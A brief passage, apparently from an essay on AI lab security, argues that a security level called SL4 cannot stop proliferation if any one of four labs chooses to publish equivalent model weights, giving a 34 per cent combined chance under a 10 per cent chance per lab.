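SL4 works best if all four laboratories adopt it, but any one of them can publish the weights of an equivalent model for everyone to use. If each laboratory independently had a 10 per cent chance of deciding that the benefits of release outweighed the risks, the chance that at least one would publish would again be 34 per cent, even if security at all four were perfect.
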